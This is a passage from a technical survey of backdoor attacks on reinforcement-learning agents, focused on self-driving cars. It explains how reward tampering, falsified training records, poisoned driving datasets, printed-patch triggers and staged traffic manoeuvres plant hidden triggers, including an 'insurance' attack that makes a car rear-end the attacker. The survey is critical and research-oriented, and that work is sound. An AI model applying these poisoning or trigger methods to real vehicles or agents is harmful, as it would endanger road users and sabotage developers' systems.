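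Editing the record afterwards also has a drawback, because the attacker can reward only actions the agent actually took. The agent chose those actions while seeing the road without the trigger, which the attacker added later. If the agent never merged right at a dangerous moment, the record contains no such merge to reward, and the attacker can only punish the other actions.

### Rewards that stay within bounds

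The fine of 7.2 in the car example is six times the designer's penalty for a crash. A developer could catch it by checking for rewards outside the normal range, and many training programs routinely clip or rescale rewards. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, by the same group, reports that SleeperNets and TrojDRL produced rewards between −5 and 6 in the Atari game Q*bert, where natural rewards lie between 0 and 1.

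The group's newer attack, Q-Incept, keeps rewards within their natural range by falsifying the record of what the agent did. The attacker finds a step where the agent made a good move, adds the trigger to the observation, and replaces the recorded action with the target action. The attacker then sets the reward to the highest value seen so far. For example, if the car kept its lane and drove on safely, the altered record shows that it merged right and drove on safely. The agent learns that, when the trigger is present, merging right has the result that keeping its lane would actually have.

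The table compares the approaches in the car example, assuming that the developer clips rewards to the range −1.2 to 0.8 in the last two cases.

| Tampering | Learned value of the crashing action | Learned value of a safe action | The agent prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rewards of 1 and −1 | 1 | 6.2 | Safe action |
| SleeperNets, no limits | 1 | 0 | Crash |
| SleeperNets, clipped | 0.8 | 6.0 | Safe action |
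| Falsified actions, clipped | 8.0 | 6.0 | Crash |

To find useful steps to poison, the attacker trains his own network on the agent's untriggered experience and uses it to estimate how much better or worse than average each action was. He favours steps where the action was much better or much worse. Where the action was bad, he leaves it in the record and sets the reward to the lowest value seen, so that actions other than the target look worse under the trigger. A strong TrojDRL attacker instead forces the agent to take the target action, which makes the agent try it more often but does nothing about its bad consequences.

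The researchers prove that, with rewards kept in bounds, the target action is optimal in every triggered state and the best policy elsewhere stays the same. Their proof assumes an idealised environment that carries out the best available action when the agent picks the target action. Q-Incept only imitates this by editing records using estimated values, so the guarantee does not extend to the attack as they ran it.

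Highway merging was one of the two hardest tasks for the Q-Incept attack. It succeeded 61.6% of the time with 10% of training steps poisoned (standard deviation 23.3 percentage points across five training runs) and 53.0% of the time with 7.5% poisoned. On Q*bert, Frogger and Pacman, it succeeded 100% of the time with 0.3% of steps poisoned.

The older attacks almost always failed on the highway under the same limits. With 10% of training steps poisoned, SleeperNets succeeded 1.5% of the time and TrojDRL 1.2%. For a developer who clips rewards, these figures are more relevant than the 100% success rate that SleeperNets achieved with unlimited rewards and far less poisoning. An attacker would need deep access to the training process to alter a tenth of all steps.

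The researchers suggest several reasons for the difficulty. Rewards in this task are never negative, so the attacker cannot give the agent a negative reward for ignoring the trigger. Agents also learn the task very quickly, and a crash ends the episode, so the agent loses a lot of later reward. They conclude that how a developer sets up a task might itself weaken backdoor attacks. Relying on this for driving in general would be risky, because many driving reward functions include penalties, including Yu and Liu's.

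### Which moments to poison, and how much to pay

TrojDRL poisons training data at regular intervals, and SleeperNets does so at random. BadRL, which Cui and colleagues published in 2023, concentrates on the moments when the target action would do the most damage. According to Rathbun and colleagues, the attacker first trains a separate network to estimate action values and uses it to find those moments. This requires full access to the victim's training environment, which an attacker is unlikely to have when a company keeps its simulator private.

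The choice makes sense for an attacker who wants to cause harm, because teaching a car to merge right on an empty road achieves little. But the most harmful moments are also those where F_safe − F_target is largest, so they require the highest reward. This may be why BadRL's success rate on highway merging was only 0.2%. Even when Rathbun and colleagues varied the poisoning rate and the size of the reward, the success rate never exceeded 40%.

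However, they did not test the full version of BadRL, which also optimises the trigger's appearance and requires access to the policy network's gradients to do so. They used a fixed pattern instead so that all the attacks had the same trigger. In the Atari tests by Vyas and colleagues, BadRL did much better than TrojDRL in some games, such as Space Invaders, where it succeeded 99.8% of the time and TrojDRL 26.8%.

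Choosing the size of the reward, c, is also difficult. The agent ignores the trigger if c is too small, and its normal performance suffers if c is too large. When Rathbun and colleagues tested the older attacks, they set c by hand for each task, using values from 0.05 for trading to 40 for highway merging. UNIDOOR, a 2025 attack, explores different backdoor rewards instead of relying on one chosen in advance. *Angel or Demon* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) credits this approach with making backdoor attacks easier to apply across different environments.

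### Methods that keep a network trainable

Most attack studies use plain training algorithms, but modern agents are often trained with measures against plasticity loss, the gradual decline in a network's ability to learn. Reinforcement learning is prone to it because the training data keep changing as the agent improves. Ma and colleagues examined how seven such measures affect four backdoor attacks (TrojDRL, BadRL, SleeperNets and UNIDOOR) on nine control and robotics tasks, none of which involved driving.

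The measures made little difference to attack success when the attacker poisoned an agent during its original training. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, had the largest average effect, reducing attack success by 8.84%. The effects were greater when the attacker took a finished agent and trained it further on poisoned data. In that case, weight clipping, which keeps every weight within a fixed range, reduced attack success by 17.46% on average, but it also reduced performance on the normal task by 20.19%.

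Ma and colleagues explain the effect of clipping by examining the network's weights. In a backdoored agent, a few weights had grown unusually large, which suggests that the backdoor depends on a small number of connections. Clipping reduces these weights but also damages connections that the normal task needs, and the two sets of connections then compete as the network rebuilds them.

One measure, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), helped the attacker. It steers training toward weights that can change slightly without much effect on the network's error, which makes a backdoor harder to remove. In the robotics tasks, SAM raised the average success rate of attacks on finished agents from 17.8% to 32.6% and also improved normal performance. Combinations of measures also tended to strengthen backdoors, with success rates as high as 41.8% in the robotics tasks, even though most of the measures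 weakened backdoors individually.

These averages are far below the near-perfect rates in the Atari studies, so adding a backdoor to a finished robotics agent remained difficult even with help. But an attacker who does the extra training can also choose the methods that suit the attack, so the other measures that weaken backdoors protect a developer mainly when the developer decides how the agent trains.

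### Backdoors that need no tampered rewards

In the attack by Liu and colleagues, a corrupt training partner teaches the victim agent. The attack shows that an attacker can exploit the way the agent takes future rewards into account when choosing actions. In the inequality above, the attacker leaves c at zero and makes F_target larger than F_safe.

The attacker gives the partner two policies, one that plays to win and one that loses as quickly as possible from any position. The partner normally plays to win. To perform the trigger, it does nothing for a few steps, then infers the victim's response from how the game changes. If the victim responds as the attacker wants, the partner switches to the losing policy until it has given away a set amount of reward. The victim's rewards are all genuine, and the response does earn reward during training. It no longer does when a later opponent uses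 the same trigger and then plays to win.

The attack worked best on agents with memory. In the game Boxing, with a 3% trigger probability, it succeeded 91.3% of the time against an agent with an LSTM network and 35.0% against one that saw only the ten most recent frames. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the delay between the response and its reward, because a network with memory can more easily connect the two. They describe the attack as stealthy, but in one set of Pong tests the victim's average score against a normal opponent fell from 18.9 to 15.3, which a developer might notice if they had a clean agent for comparison.

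The malicious rollout buffer built by Vyas and colleagues tampers with rewards from inside software that the developer installs. Its results closely resemble those they obtained for TrojDRL, as expected given the similar tampering. The agent took the target action at least 96% of the time in Pong, Seaquest and Beam Rider, but only 23% to 31% of the time in Breakout, Q*bert and Space Invaders.

The other attack inserts the backdoor without training. The attacker takes a trained policy and chooses one neuron in its first layer. He removes the neuron's connections to everything outside the trigger area and adjusts the rest so that it responds only to something very close to the trigger. He then strengthens a path from that neuron through the later layers to the target action. Because the agent does not learn the target action through reward, the attacker does not have to make that action more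 valuable than safe driving.

This attack made the agent take the target action at least 99% of the time in all six games. Normal performance stayed at 94% or more of a clean agent's in four games but fell to 87% in Seaquest and 85% in Q*bert, presumably because the edited neurons had contributed to normal play.

Attacks with a lower success rate sometimes did more damage. In Space Invaders, the weight-editing attack succeeded every time and reduced the score by 73%. The buffer attack made the agent take the target action only 23% of the time, but it reduced the score by 78%.

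An attacker can also combine these methods. *TrojanTO* describes a case in which an attacker plants one backdoor during training and adds another to the finished model, either as a second threat or because the attacker's aims have changed.

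## Triggers placed in what the agent observes

An observation trigger changes only the agent's input, not the traffic. If the true situation is s and the agent would normally observe o, the trigger makes it observe δ(o) instead, and it chooses its action from that. What happens next still depends only on s and the action, so the trigger can cause harm only by changing the agent's choice of action. If the agent brakes, for example, the car slows exactly as it would have without the trigger, and the lorry behind is just as close.

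*Plan2Cleanse* (2026), a study of defences, similarly distinguishes perturbation-based attacks, which adapt backdoor methods from image classification, from adversarial-agent attacks, in which an opponent's moves serve as the trigger.

### Stamped pixels, printed patches and false readings

Observation triggers include three cases that differ greatly in practice. In the simplest, the attacker overwrites part of the digital image on its way from the camera to the network, so the network receives the same pixel values in the same place every time. TrojDRL's patch in the corner of an Atari screen works this way.

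An attacker can put a printed patch in the camera's view, such as a sheet of paper on the ground or a sticker on a sign. It makes sense to count this as an observation trigger because no vehicle has moved and the road is as drivable as before. However, the patch does resemble an environment trigger in that it physically changes the world and the sensors record it accurately. The pixels it produces in the camera image change as the car moves.

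The remaining case concerns agents like Yu and Liu's, which receive a list of numbers instead of an image. The attacker replaces one of the numbers, such as the speed of the car ahead, which destroys information the agent needs. If the car ahead is doing 20 metres per second and the agent receives a reading of 30, even a clean agent will probably get too close. A false reading is therefore less likely to meet Kiourti and colleagues' condition that a clean agent should ignore the trigger than a patch over a corner of the sky, which hides almost nothing.

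*BAFFLE* allows a rough comparison of the two kinds of trigger, because it uses a stamped patch in its driving task and altered velocities in three simulated robot tasks. The triggers reduced clean agents' returns by 1.3% in driving and 4.0% in the robot tasks. They reduced poisoned agents' returns by 17.2% and about 31%, so the backdoor caused most of the loss in both cases.

### A poisoned driving dataset

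In *BAFFLE*, Gong, Yang and colleagues poison recorded data. Their attacker can alter the files but has no access to the simulator or the training process, and doesn't know which learning algorithm the victim will use. The driving task is the CARLA lane-keeping task described earlier. The agent receives a small colour image of the road and is trained on about 100,000 recorded steps.

The attacker first needs bad actions to plant. Searching the recordings for low-reward actions is unreliable because a reasonable driver produced the recordings, so even the worst actions in them may be fairly harmless. Lowering the rewards for good actions is also not enough, because it makes the agent less likely to take them when the trigger is present but doesn't teach it to take a bad one.

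The researchers instead train a second agent on the same data to minimise the return. In the driving task, this agent should leave its lane as quickly as possible. The method suits recorded data because the recordings cover many situations. An agent that learned by trial and error would fail immediately, for example by making a robot fall over at the start, and would never learn how to fail in other situations.

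The attacker then picks 10% of the recorded steps at random. In each one, the attacker adds a white patch (less than 1% of the image) in the top left corner, replaces the recorded action with the one the bad agent would take, and sets the reward higher than three quarters of the rewards in the dataset. A much higher reward would be easier to notice. As in Q-Incept, a later attack, the altered record pairs a bad action with the results of a sensible one.

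The researchers trained nine agents on the poisoned data, each with a different algorithm, and averaged each agent's returns over 100 drives. Without the trigger, poisoning lowered returns in the driving task by only 0.7%. When the patch appeared for 20 consecutive steps, about a tenth of a typical drive, the average return fell from 167 to 50. The researchers report this as a 47.4% loss on the scale described earlier, which runs from the deliberately bad agent to the best clean one. When the patch appeared for about the same total number of steps, but one step at a time, the loss was 20.1%.

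The 47.4% loss overstates the damage to agents that could drive. Five of the nine agents had returns below 50 even without the trigger, and these lost 58% on average. The largest loss, 94%, was for an agent whose return fell from −16 to −135. A developer might consider using only the three agents whose returns without the trigger were 400 or more. These lost 35.5%, 36.1% and 9.1%, an average of 27%.

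The agent that lost 9.1% was trained with the implicit Q-learning algorithm. This algorithm is not a reliable defence, because agents trained with it lost around 60% in two of the robot tasks. Agents in the robot tasks were generally more vulnerable, with average losses of 53.9% to 64.7%. The researchers suggest that the driving trigger was harder to plant because it took up so little of the observation.

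More recent models may resist this kind of poisoning better. *TrojanTO* found that attacks based on altered rewards largely failed against trajectory optimisation models, which treat a drive as a sequence and predict the next action in it. The paper attributes the failure to the way these models learn from sequences and to the size of their networks. But it also presents an attack that inserts a backdoor into such a model after training.

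### Choosing which number to change

The altered velocities in BAFFLE's robot tasks were median values from the dataset. In *TooBadRL*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined how much such choices matter. They poisoned agents during training on nine simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole or making a one-legged robot hop. None of the tasks involves traffic, but the method could apply to any driving agent that takes a list of numbers as input.

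The attacker lets the agent train normally until its performance levels off, because in the hopping task, poisoning from the start kept normal performance near zero throughout training. The attacker then uses Shapley values, a tool from cooperative game theory, to choose which input to alter. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the agent's output when that input is added, taken over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. Inputs not yet added are held at their average values.

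Suppose a driving agent has two inputs, the gap to the car ahead and that car's speed. It brakes with a probability of 0.1 when both inputs are set to their average values, 0.5 when only the gap has its real value, 0.2 when only the speed does, and 0.9 when both do. Switching the gap to its real value raises the probability by 0.4 if the gap is switched first and by 0.7 if it is switched second. Its Shapley value is the average of these increases, 0.55. The speed raises the probability by 0.1 if switched first and 0.4 if switched second, so its Shapley value is 0.25. The two Shapley values add up to 0.8, the full increase from 0.1 to 0.9.

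The attacker repeats the calculation in many situations and alters the input with the largest average effect, whether positive or negative. With more than a few inputs there are too many combinations to try, so Li and colleagues estimate the effects from a sample. To choose the false reading, the attacker puts a trial value into an average state, calculates whether raising or lowering it would make the target action more likely, adjusts it that way, and repeats until the value stops changing.

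Li and colleagues score each attack by the harmonic mean of normal performance N and attack success A,

2NA / (N + A)

which is low if either of them is low. In the hopping task, the optimised value scored 0.983. The midpoint of the input's observed range scored 0.733, its maximum 0.410 and a random value 0.162. Altering every input scored 0.970, slightly less than altering the best one alone. If this carried over to driving, an attacker would need to falsify only one reading.

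Li and colleagues also compared TooBadRL with five other attacks. It had the highest average score in all nine tasks, but its lead was less than 0.005 in three of them. The introduction gives 0.9994 as the attack success rate for Acrobot, in which the agent swings a jointed pendulum, but the results list this number as the combined score. In the main comparison, the attack success rate for the same task and algorithm is 0.948.

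A deeper problem is that we can't tell from these success rates how much the backdoor contributed. The search for the best value starts with a clean agent, so it favours values that already push that agent toward the target action. This makes the trigger partly an adversarial example. The success rate counts every triggered state in which the agent takes the target action, without subtracting how often a clean agent would have done the same. In a driving agent, the method might well select the gap to the car ahead. A false gap would endanger even a clean agent, though an attacker may not care what causes the crash.

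The attack also depends on choosing the right trigger value. When Li and colleagues added random noise of up to 0.05 in either direction during the search, the scores in four tasks fell to between 0.83 and 0.86. With noise of up to 0.10, scores fell to about 0.2 or lower in several tasks. They treat this as a guide to how well the attack would work with noisy sensors, but they added the noise while choosing the trigger, not to the readings of a finished agent.

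### Hiding the trigger in insensitive directions

SpecDRL, by contrast, looks for the changes to which the agent is least sensitive and embeds the trigger there (*Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ICML 2026).

Some small changes to an image hardly affect a clean agent because the image has thousands of pixels and the agent has only a few outputs. If d is a small change to the observation, the outputs change by approximately Jd, where the matrix J contains the slope of each output with respect to each input. With so many more inputs than outputs, Jd is almost zero for many directions d. A clean agent hardly reacts to a small trigger in one of these directions, as Kiourti and colleagues' third condition requires, so poisoned training has to create the response.

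SpecDRL also mainly poisons the most influential steps and adjusts the rewards so that the agent's value estimates stay nearly consistent. It achieved almost 100% attack success on 12 Atari games while maintaining normal performance.

To trigger a backdoor in a car with a faint pattern designed to match a network's blind spots, an attacker seems to need access to the digital image. A physical copy of the pattern would have to survive printing, changes in distance and camera noise, none of which occur in an Atari game.

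### Why a patch is harder to use on a road

Much of this work is open to the objection that an attacker cannot write to a car's camera feed. Stamping a patch on an image takes a line or two of code in a simulator, but in a moving car the attacker would have to break into the software between the camera and the network. Anyone who could do that could probably interfere with the driving more directly.

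*BAFFLE* suggests that the attacker could put a small sign on the road. But the patch in its experiments stays in the same corner of the image and at the same size while it is present, which no roadside sign could do. Something stuck to the windscreen or lens might, but the attacker would need access to the car. The trigger still worked almost as well when the researchers added random noise to the whole image, but this noise changed the brightness of the pixels, not the size, shape or position of the patch.

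Those changes can be large. Suppose a camera 1.5 metres above the road has a 60-degree field of view, and the software scales its image down to 84 pixels across, as in the robot experiment below. A one-metre square sheet lying flat on the road 10 metres ahead is about 7 pixels wide and 1 pixel high. At 20 metres, it is less than 4 pixels wide and about a quarter of a pixel high. A car travelling at 25 metres per second covers the 10 metres between these two positions in 0.4 seconds.

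An upright sign would avoid the flattening, and a sharper image would help the attacker, but shade, rain and headlights would still alter the colours. Even in a game seen from above, the roadside pattern described earlier had less effect when it was farther from the track.

### A printed patch on a real robot

Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, tested whether a printed patch could work as a trigger on a physical robot. Their robot, a small wheeled TurtleBot3, had to reach a goal indoors without hitting stationary obstacles. Its policy received a camera image and 36 distance readings from a lidar, a laser scanner. The attacker could put a patch on the floor but had no control over the lidar readings, which varied from run to run.

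The researchers trained a clean policy in a simulator, then continued training on a mixture of clean and poisoned data. They poisoned the 5% of steps with the largest advantages, positive or negative, because these steps influence learning the most. In each one, they inserted a patch into the camera image and adjusted the policy toward a chosen command: turn left, turn right, drive straight or stop.

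The researchers generated the patches with a diffusion model, a network that creates images by gradually removing noise. It produced patches to suit each camera image instead of one fixed pattern, and they trained it alongside the policy to make the patches more effective. They also varied the patches' brightness and contrast and covered parts of them at random. For the real-world test, they printed a generated patch and placed it on the robot's route.

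The table compares the new attack with three older ones, using the same poisoning rate and the same random variations. It shows how often the robot reached its goal without the patch and how often it carried out the attacker's command with the patch. PPO and TRPO are algorithms for training the policy.

| Attack | Goal reached, PPO | Command followed, PPO | Goal reached, TRPO | Command followed, TRPO |
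|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | – | 93.4% | – |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% | 82.5% | 43.9% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% | 88.2% | 46.5% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% | 87.9% | 11.9% |
| Huang and colleagues | 89.1% | 83.5% | 90.7% | 76.3% |

SleeperNets did worst, although it had succeeded every time in its inventors' simulated tests. This is a good reason to doubt that simulated success rates carry over to physical machines. The comparison is less fair as a test of the patches themselves, because TrojDRL and SleeperNets work through rewards, while Huang and colleagues pushed the policy directly toward the target command. Their method also requires more access than they describe. Their stated attacker can alter only a small share of the training data, but adding a training objective would require control of the training code.

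Each part of the method contributed to the attack's success with PPO. The success rate fell from 83.5% to 43.4% with a single fixed patch, to 56.7% without the random variations, and to 51.6% when the researchers poisoned random steps. Poisoning 15% of steps raised the success rate to 89.4%, but the robot then reached its goal in only 81.6% of untriggered runs.

Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage of varied patches to the lidar. They argue that a fixed patch appears with different lidar readings each time, which makes the response unreliable, and that training on a whole family of patches reduces this variation. Write ℓ(p, s) for the attack's error with patch p and lidar reading s. Averaging over patches does reduce the variance in the sense that

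Var_s(E_p[ℓ(p, s)]) ≤ E_p[Var_s(ℓ(p, s))]

where E_p is the average over patches and Var_s is the variance over lidar readings. This compares the family with its typical member, however, and a particular fixed patch could still be more consistent than the family as a whole. The robot also sees one printed patch at a time, so no averaging takes place when the attacker uses it.

A simpler explanation is that a policy trained on many versions of a patch learns to tolerate distortions from the printer and camera. The experiments don't show which explanation is right, because none was run without the lidar.

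The table doesn't show how often the clean robots followed the command by chance, and a robot avoiding obstacles has to turn left and right anyway. But the lowest rate in the table is 11.9%, which suggests that chance explains only a small part of the 76.3% and 83.5%. The published rates have no error ranges, so small differences between attacks may mean little.

### From an indoor robot to a car

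These results show that a printed patch can activate a backdoor in a physical machine, even when the attacker controls only one of its sensors. But this robot is very different from a car. Its top speed was 0.22 metres per second, less than a hundredth of a car's speed on a highway. At 22 camera frames per second, the robot moved at most one centimetre between frames, while a car travelling at 25 metres per second would move more than a metre. The robot therefore had far more opportunities to see the patch from a favourable position.

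The training also did little to prepare the policy for a fast approach. The patch always filled the same square near the bottom of the image, and the random scaling step resized the pattern but then returned it to its original size. This was evidently enough for a slow robot and a nearby patch on the floor. A driving policy would need to recognise the patch as it grew from a speck to a large shape in about a second, in changing light and among moving vehicles. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one kind of robot and one combination of sensors.

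A printed patch also needs a policy that takes in images. A sheet of paper on the road would affect Yu and Liu's agent only if the perception software mistook the paper for a vehicle or misjudged where the real ones were. (Patches aimed at lane detection, which a later section covers, attack perception itself.)

An attacker could try to give such an agent a false speed by sending deceptive signals to the radar or breaking into the car's internal network. Both require technical skill, and the second requires access to the car. It would be much easier to drive in front of the victim at the chosen speed, so that the reading is accurate and the trigger is part of the traffic. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* extends this idea to the trajectories of several vehicles.

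## Triggers made by steering traffic into a chosen state

An attacker can set off an environment trigger just by driving, for example by slowing to a certain speed at a certain distance in front of the victim. How practical this is depends on the traffic state the attacker has to create.

*Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (Ashcraft and Karra, 2021) gives a formal definition that covers such cases. If Ω is the set of observations the environment can produce, an in-distribution trigger is a pattern in observations that belong to Ω, and a "simple" trigger is a pattern in observations that don't. For example, a ball in Breakout with a particular position, speed and direction is an in-distribution trigger, while a grey square stamped on the corner of an Atari screen is a simple one.

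They tested the idea in a grid world where an agent has to reach a green square without stepping in lava. A river of lava with one gap crosses the grid, which also contains a line of three lava squares. When this line touches the river to form a cross or a T, the agent earns a reward only by walking into that lava. After training, the agent reached the green square in 97 of 100 episodes without the pattern and walked into the lava in 94 of 100 episodes with it.

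So an agent can learn to respond to an unusual arrangement of ordinary objects. But the researchers set the layout before each episode began, so no one had to create it by acting within the environment. Applying the result to a road assumes that an attacker can arrange moving vehicles as freely as the researchers arranged lava.

Ashcraft and Karra also built an example in which the agents' own movements create the trigger. Several pursuers have to surround an evader, and one of them learns to stop when it is one step away from completing the task. This pattern is in-distribution because it occurs in every successful chase. That also makes it a poor backdoor, since the pursuer would always stop one step short and its owner would soon notice.

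### Reachable, rare and ordinary

Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, therefore also required that the triggering circumstances be extremely rare in normal operation and that an attacker be able to bring them about on purpose. One of their own examples fails the second requirement. Their trigger in Breakout is a missing tile, which looks like part of the game, but they acknowledge that the game's mechanics make a gap in that place practically impossible.

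The attacker needs a traffic state that one driver can create, that seldom occurs by chance, and that doesn't look odd to witnesses or to anyone inspecting the training data, but these requirements conflict.

Suppose a trigger requires the ego vehicle's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them each to fall in a range containing a tenth of its ordinary values. If the three were independent, the trigger would occur by chance in one moment out of 1,000. The attacker directly controls only the speed of the car ahead, so wider ranges would make the trigger easier for him to reach. But if he widened each range to contain a fifth of ordinary values, the trigger would occur by chance eight times as often.

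Triggers that involve more vehicles are rarer in ordinary traffic, even when each car drives normally, but the attacker needs accomplices to stage them. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, the researchers preferred two-car triggers because any passing car would set off a trigger based on one car passing the ego vehicle. They searched recordings of American traffic from 2005 and 2006 and found that two cars passing on both sides at once made up 0.130% of passing events. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 cars, each passed 100 times a day, would have 130 accidental triggers a day.

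The other two patterns were rarer, at 0.100% and 0.065%, but these figures are rougher because the researchers divided by the number of events counted for the first pattern. An agent may also respond to manoeuvres the attacker did not intend as triggers. Without counterexamples in the training data, manoeuvres similar to the trigger made the car fail in 78% to 100% of drives.

An attacker can also make a trigger rarer by specifying where the other vehicles must be. In Yu and Liu's simulations, some ordinary vehicles happened to drive as the trigger required but were in the wrong position relative to the ego vehicle.

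### A car that dissolves traffic jams

*Stop-and-Go*, by Wang and colleagues, is the earliest driving study covered here to use an environment trigger. It builds on an experiment in which evenly spaced drivers on a circular track were told to keep the same constant speed, but soon produced waves of stopping and starting. Later work showed that one automated car could remove the waves by carefully controlling its speed.

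Wang and colleagues recreated this in SUMO, a traffic simulator. Their main track is a single-lane ring 230 metres long with 21 vehicles, one of which is a learned agent. The others follow a standard mathematical model of human driving. The agent observes its own position and speed and those of the car ahead, and it chooses an acceleration. Its reward is

r = [1 − D/v]⁺ + [1 − C/c]⁺

where D measures how far the speeds of all vehicles are from the desired speed v, C measures how much the speeds changed since the last step, and c is the largest possible change. The symbol [ ]⁺ means that a negative value counts as zero. About 50 seconds after taking control, the clean agent had smoothed the traffic into a steady flow at 3.8 metres per second, or roughly 14 kilometres per hour, with gaps of about 5 metres.

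The reward has no term for collisions. Traffic at a standstill gets no reward for speed but the maximum for smoothness, so the reward understates the damage from a crash that blocks the ring.

### Choosing the state with traffic physics

The trigger is a combination of the agent's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between the two cars. Wang and colleagues kept only combinations that could occur in traffic, with speeds below the free-flow limit and no overlapping cars. Human drivers differ in reaction time and braking, so the researchers estimated the spread of these quantities from simulated data and required each constraint to hold with a probability of about 95%.

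In the congestion attack, the attacker drives the car in front of the agent. When the agent is moving fairly fast with another car close behind, the attacker slows down a little, and the backdoor makes the agent brake hard. The human driver behind reacts late and has to brake even harder, as does the next driver, so a wave of braking travels backward through the traffic. A second trigger then makes the agent speed up, which strengthens the wave. Because the wave moves away from the attacker, witnesses would have trouble tracing it to him.

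The insurance attack is meant to make the agent run into the attacker's car, since in many countries the driver behind is liable. The researchers looked for states in which the attacker is driving too fast for the gap ahead and the agent is following closely. A driver would be expected to slow down there, so the attacker's braking looks natural. When the attacker brakes, the backdoored agent accelerates as if the attacker had sped up. The gap between the two cars keeps shrinking, so the trigger stays active until the crash.

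To implant the backdoor, the researchers recorded the clean agent's responses to 80,000 genuine observations, added 800 trigger observations (about 1% of the data) paired with harmful accelerations, and retrained the agent on the mixture. The agent learns the harmful action by copying it, so the attacker doesn't need to reward crashing.

Wang and colleagues also argue mathematically that the number of trigger samples needn't grow with the complexity of the traffic. They derive a sufficient sample size of

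N ≥ (4√π × range / ε)⁵

for estimating the distribution of a quantity such as reaction time, where the range is the difference between its largest and smallest values and ε is the tolerated error. (A second bound, which matters less here, limits the chance of an unlucky sample.) But with 800 samples, the formula guarantees only an error below 1.9 times the entire range, which is no guarantee at all. It also concerns the estimation of traffic quantities, whereas the attacker needs to know how many examples a network requires to learn a backdoor. The evidence that 800 were enough is experimental.

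### One lane and two

In the congestion attack, the attacker slowed to 3.64 m/s. The backdoored agent braked at 2.1 m/s², whereas the clean agent would have accelerated at 0.18 m/s². Stop-and-go waves returned within about 25 seconds, and some cars stopped. This was a single demonstration, so we don't know how often the attack would work.

The evidence for the insurance attack is stronger. The agent crashed in all 20 simulations, each with different starting conditions, which puts the true success rate at about 86% or higher, at 95% confidence. In the same situation, the clean agent braked at 2.98 m/s² and avoided the crash, so the backdoor was responsible. To check whether overfitting had made the original agent vulnerable, the researchers also trained an agent with a penalty on large weights, and the attack still worked.

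Without the trigger, the backdoored agent earned an average total reward of 468.198, against 469.210 for the clean one, a loss of 0.2% that is well within the researchers' 1% limit. The averages come from three set-ups of 400 seconds each, which is only 20 minutes of driving if each was run once. Even if no accidental crash occurred in that time, the data could not rule out a rate of nine an hour. But the test was demanding in one respect, because the agent took over while the stop-and-go waves were still present, when short gaps and sudden speed differences are common.

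The second track has two lanes with 21 vehicles in each, and the agent can change lanes. Wang and colleagues report only the insurance attack on this track, in a single run. The agent hit the attacker's car, and the crash blocked one lane and caused stop-and-go waves in the other. Because the crash caused this congestion, there is no evidence that the separate congestion attack works on two lanes.

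The researchers also checked whether their triggers looked ordinary, using the Mahalanobis distance. This measures how far a point lies from the centre of a dataset while allowing for correlations, such as the tendency of cars to leave larger gaps at higher speeds. The triggers for the congestion and insurance attacks had distances of 15.48 and 8.8, both below the threshold of 26.98 that contained 99% of genuine data, so an inspector looking for outliers would probably miss them. But the closer a trigger is to the bulk of normal traffic, the more likely normal traffic is to activate the backdoor by accident.

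### From the ring to the road

A single-lane ring road makes the attack unusually easy. Nobody can overtake, cut in or turn off, so the attacker stays directly in front of the victim. The victim's speed is also predictable because the agent's task is to hold it steady. On an open road, the attacker would have no more control over that speed than Huang and colleagues' attacker had over the robot's lidar readings.

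The attack would work on a public road only if the attacker could identify a backdoored car, get in front of it and match the chosen speed closely enough while the victim was travelling at the right speed and distance. It could also fail if the victim's sensors measured these values poorly or if a separate safety system braked first, which a later section considers.

The crashes were also mild. In the single-lane run described in detail, the agent was closing on the attacker's car at about 1.8 metres per second when the trigger took effect and about 2.5 metres per second (9 kilometres per hour) when it hit it. A collision at that speed would be enough for a fraudulent insurance claim. A dangerous highway crash would need a trigger at much higher speeds, which the study didn't test.

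### An opponent who stands still

Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021), a different team from the one behind *Stop-and-Go*, use an opponent's actions as the trigger in *BACKDOORL*. They point out that an attacker can drive a car into another car's camera view but cannot make a landmark disappear. *BehaviorGuard* (2026), a study of defences, classes such interactions as sequential rather than instant triggers because they extend over several steps.

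The study used four simulated contests between two-legged or four-legged figures, such as a race past each other to opposite finish lines. The trigger was the opponent standing still for a short time. The researchers first trained a policy to lose as quickly as possible by reversing the game's reward and adding a penalty for every step. They then recorded games in which the victim played to win until it saw the trigger and played to lose afterwards. Finally, they trained an LSTM network to imitate both behaviours. The network's memory lets it keep losing after the opponent starts moving again.

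The table shows the victim's results over 1,000 games per contest. The remaining games were ties.

| Contest | Wins without trigger | Wins with trigger | Losses without trigger | Losses with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal, four-legged | 49.9% | 23.8% | 45.0% | 73.8% |
| Run to Goal, two-legged | 47.1% | 9.9% | 52.2% | 20.8% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.9% | 17.0% | 50.1% | 83.0% |
| Sumo | 28.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 34.4% |

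The trigger cut the victim's wins by 17 to 37 percentage points. Wang, Javed and colleagues also state that it made the victim lose more often, but their results contradict this for the two-legged race, where losses fell by 31 points and 69.3% of games ended in a tie. That outcome would satisfy an attacker who only wants to stop the victim from winning, but not one who wants to win.

The researchers didn't report how well a clean agent does against an opponent that stands still. This omission probably doesn't weaken their case much, since a motionless opponent should be easier to beat.

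The study also shows that a less noticeable trigger can be less effective. In the four-legged race, the victim still won 40.9% of games when the opponent stood still for 5 steps, but only 16.5% after 30 steps and 5.0% after 100. The researchers describe the trigger as indiscernible to the human eye, but they report no test with human observers and concede that a long trigger is easier to see.

The victim in these games faces one opponent, who gains when it loses. A driving agent would have to recognise the trigger in one of dozens of surrounding vehicles, most of whose drivers gain nothing from its failure. Standing still would be a poor trigger in traffic because cars regularly stop at red lights. An attacker would need a rarer movement, and these experiments don't show whether an agent could learn to recognise one among so many vehicles.

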